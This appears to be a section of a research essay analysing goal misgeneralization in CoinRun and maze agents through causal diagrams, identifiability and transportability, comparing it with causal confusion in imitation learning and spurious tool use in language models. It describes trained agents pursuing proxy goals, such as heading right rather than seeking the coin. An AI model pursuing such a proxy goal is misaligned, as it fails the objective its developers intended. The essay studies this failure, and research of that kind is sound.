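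Deterministic arrows also make it harder to recover a diagram from data. Analysts often assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the diagram's structure implies it. In CoinRun, anyone who knows C also knows E and W. E and W therefore don't vary once C is given, so they count as independent despite the arrow from E to W. No one could tell from a table of the three positions which one determines the others.

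### Training data cannot identify the goal

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal question identifiable if its answer must be the same in any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data. Two models of CoinRun, one with a reward of 10 × Touch and one with a reward of 10 × Finish, produce the same data on ordinary levels. But touching a coin halfway along a level would earn the character 10 points in the first model and 0 in the second, so the reward for touching it there is not identifiable from ordinary levels.

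This argument does not involve a common cause. It also clarifies the comparison that Langosco and colleagues make with inverse reinforcement learning. They cite Amin and Singh, who point out that some rewards can never be told apart because they lead to the same choices in every situation, as when one is ten times the other. CoinRun's ambiguity is different because new situations can resolve it.

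The description fits "reach the end" exactly but "move right" only loosely, because an agent rewarded for progress would also have received reward in failed runs. For moving right, the data leave the policy's behaviour in new levels undetermined.

### The placement rule changes between training and test

Pearl and Bareinboim also ask when a causal effect measured in one population applies in another, a property they call transportability. In one example, researchers measure a treatment's effect in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The answer depends on why the populations differ, so Pearl and Bareinboim add square nodes to an ordinary causal diagram, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations.

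A diagram that covers both ordinary and relocated-coin levels needs one square, the placement rule K, pointing to C. Every other mechanism, including the reward for touching the coin, is the same in both kinds of level.

For the two cities, Pearl and Bareinboim take the treatment's effect at each age and average these effects using New York's ages. The same calculation for CoinRun would use the distance between the coin and the level end, d = E − C:

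P*(reward | do(head right)) = Σ_d P(reward | do(head right), d) × P*(d).

The star marks relocated-coin levels, and "do" means that someone makes the agent follow this policy. Ordinary training gives an estimate only for d = 0, but most relocated-coin levels have other values of d. The 2% experiment supplied examples of these. A programmer who knows that the reward is 10 × Touch can work out the missing terms without running any levels, but the agent learns only from pictures and rewards.

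Transportability describes the actor's failure well. Heading right worked under one placement rule, but its success did not carry over to the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might find the true cause of its reward by learning predictors that stay reliable across varied training environments. This would not help on ordinary CoinRun levels, because the wall predicts reward as reliably as the coin does in all of them.

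### A comparison with causal confusion

The best precedent for using "confounding" here comes from imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the program learns to brake when it sees the light. The confounder is the previous situation and action, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, and the earlier braking also turned on the light.

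To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave programs the expert's previous action as an input in several control tasks and Atari games. The programs still predicted the expert's actions well on new recordings, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed altogether. The paper also cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a program given the car's past path predicted the expert better than a program without it. When the two programs drove, however, the one given the past path covered only 54% of the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

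Similarly, CoinRun agents do very well on new levels from the same generator but fail once a relation that held in training changes. However, the remedy de Haan and colleagues propose shows a difference between the two cases. They train one network to represent a separate policy for every possible set of causes, which means 2^n policies for n variables. They then choose among the policies by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the policies and comparing their rewards.

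Comparing rewards on ordinary CoinRun levels would not distinguish a policy that follows the coin from one that follows the wall, because both earn 10 points. Letting the driving program drive can reveal its mistake, since its actions affect when the light comes on. A CoinRun agent's actions cannot separate the coin from the wall, because the generator places both before the episode begins.

Hiding the misleading cue is a good solution in the brake light example but would probably help less in CoinRun. If training images never showed the end wall, the critic would lose one of its cues, but the actor could still earn the full reward by heading right and avoiding obstacles.

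*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from demonstrations, has an example closer to the coin and the wall. A robot learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, so it may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which the paper calls causal confusion. Causal confusion can also affect rewards learned from people's preferences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study that found it in three robot tasks, even with many preference comparisons.

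### Should the name stay?

The best reason to keep the term "confounding" is that it helps researchers see what kind of data they need. *Causal Inference* defines systematic bias as a problem that remains even with an infinite sample, and in an infinite supply of ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin would still be next to the wall. The term also suggests intervention as the remedy. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the starting state of a task to find out which observations are misleading, then hides them from the policy. Moving the coin before an episode begins is also an intervention on the starting state.

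The best reason to drop the term "confounding" is that a common cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two goals to coincide. They would still coincide if every level had the same length, even though E would then be constant and could not be a common cause. If the coin always lay five units short of the end, E would still be a common cause, but the goals would differ. Whether they coincide depends on whether any training episode rewards one goal and not the other.

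"Confounding" is therefore a good name for the relation between the wall and the reward, but not for the whole failure. It is more accurate to say that training left the goal unidentified and the test then changed the rule for placing the coin. This description covers both the actor and the critic, and it does not imply that the actor was wrong about the effect of moving right in training.

Recent work also mostly uses other terms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes CoinRun's proxy as strongly correlated with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, separates two problems that could both be called "confounding". In one, an agent relies on features that correlate with reward without causing it. In the other, a hidden variable changes the result of the same action in the same situation, which biases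 the agent's advantage estimates. The critic's reliance on the wall is an example of the first problem. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies the memory of AI agents, uses "spurious correlation" as the general term and lists a common cause as one of three patterns that can produce it.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a causal diagram of the CoinRun failure itself.

### Why the diagram cannot predict the winning goal

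Whichever name we use, the diagram shows only that the goals coincide in training. It has no variable for how easily a network learns each one. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new settings.
2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it in the test.

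The diagram and the relocated-coin test together establish the second condition. The first depends on what the agent learns from the varied levels. Langosco and colleagues stress that the two conditions are "by no means sufficient", because an agent could meet both and still learn to pursue the coin.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that skill matters, though they studied language models rather than game agents. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. In some runs they added an irrelevant tag, such as a fake web-index label, to all the factual questions. Question type was therefore a common cause of the tag and of the need for search, which is a standard case of confounding.

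When Yang and colleagues put the web-index tag on school mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. In the reverse experiment, they put code-related tags on the mathematics problems in training. These tags caused little extra use of Python on factual questions, although the link between tag and task was just as strong.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but its accuracy on the mathematics problems barely changed. The tag's meaning also mattered, because code-related tags on factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that two training sets with the same causal structure can produce different shortcuts, but with only two kinds of task, it cannot fully separate skill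 from other differences between the tasks.

### Are simpler or denser proxies more likely to win?

Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias. They predict that agents will tend to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because the proxies use simpler or more favoured features or because they give more frequent signs of success (are "denser").

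"Move right" seems to fit both parts of the prediction, because a policy can head right without recognizing a coin and can make progress at almost every timestep. "Reach the end" is no denser than "touch the coin", since each happens at most once per episode. But Langosco and colleagues did not measure how simple either goal is in CoinRun or compare proxies that differed only in density. They say that moving right appears to be easier to learn, and they leave to future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

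They also offer density as one possible explanation for the result in their own version of Keys and Chests. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Picking up keys brings success more often than opening chests does, but the experiment did not vary the size of that difference.

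The closest test of a proxy's prominence is the dish experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which adding copies of the dish to the agent's observations made the agent more likely to pursue it. A similar CoinRun test could make the coin much larger on the screen and leave it at the end of every training level. The causal diagram would stay the same, but the agent might learn a different goal.

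### Colour, shape and the luck of the random seed

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had identified the goal equally well in training. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked its way to the gem. This looked like a preference for colour.

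*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, found problems with that interpretation. The original game shrank its images before the agent saw them, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. The researchers therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Across the study, they trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

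The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The same training procedure had produced agents that seemed to favour shape and others that seemed to favour colour.

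An agent's apparent preference for shape can come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on green can still detect a green line, while one that relies on red may detect only the yellow gem.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel was an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

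The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and found that some behaved uniquely. For example, only one agent both remained highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers caution that their simple maze may not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues saw agents run right consistently across random seeds. In both games' causal diagrams, two features or goals coincide throughout training, yet the result was stable in CoinRun and depended on luck in the other game. The CoinRun experiments used far fewer training runs, so they could easily have missed an exception that occurs once in 500.

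### A model of how features compete

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tries to predict which features agents will pursue. When Brown and Young's maze agents chose between two objects, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Both groups trained agents with PPO in mazes, so agents trained this way do not always prefer colour.

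Brown and Young's model gives each feature a salience, which controls how quickly an agent comes to value it. In a simplified version, the agent starts with no preferences, and training on one feature does not affect the value of another. If the goal object has a shape with salience s₁ and a colour with salience s₂, their equations give the shape this share of the object's value:

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²).

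If the shape is twice as salient as the colour, it gets 80% of the value and the colour gets 20%. The two features always appear together, so they predict the reward equally well, and the agent divides the value between them according to their saliences, which a causal diagram doesn't include.

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of others. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the choices of 298 agents, and it predicted those choices better than the alternatives they tried. When they fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it could also predict the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence.

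The saliences come from the behaviour of trained agents, so the model cannot predict which feature will win before anyone has trained an agent on similar features. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, so it is hard to tell whether any particular agent's preference is a lasting bias or luck. Finally, the model assigns value only to the features of objects, not to directions of movement, so it cannot explain why CoinRun's actor learned to move right.
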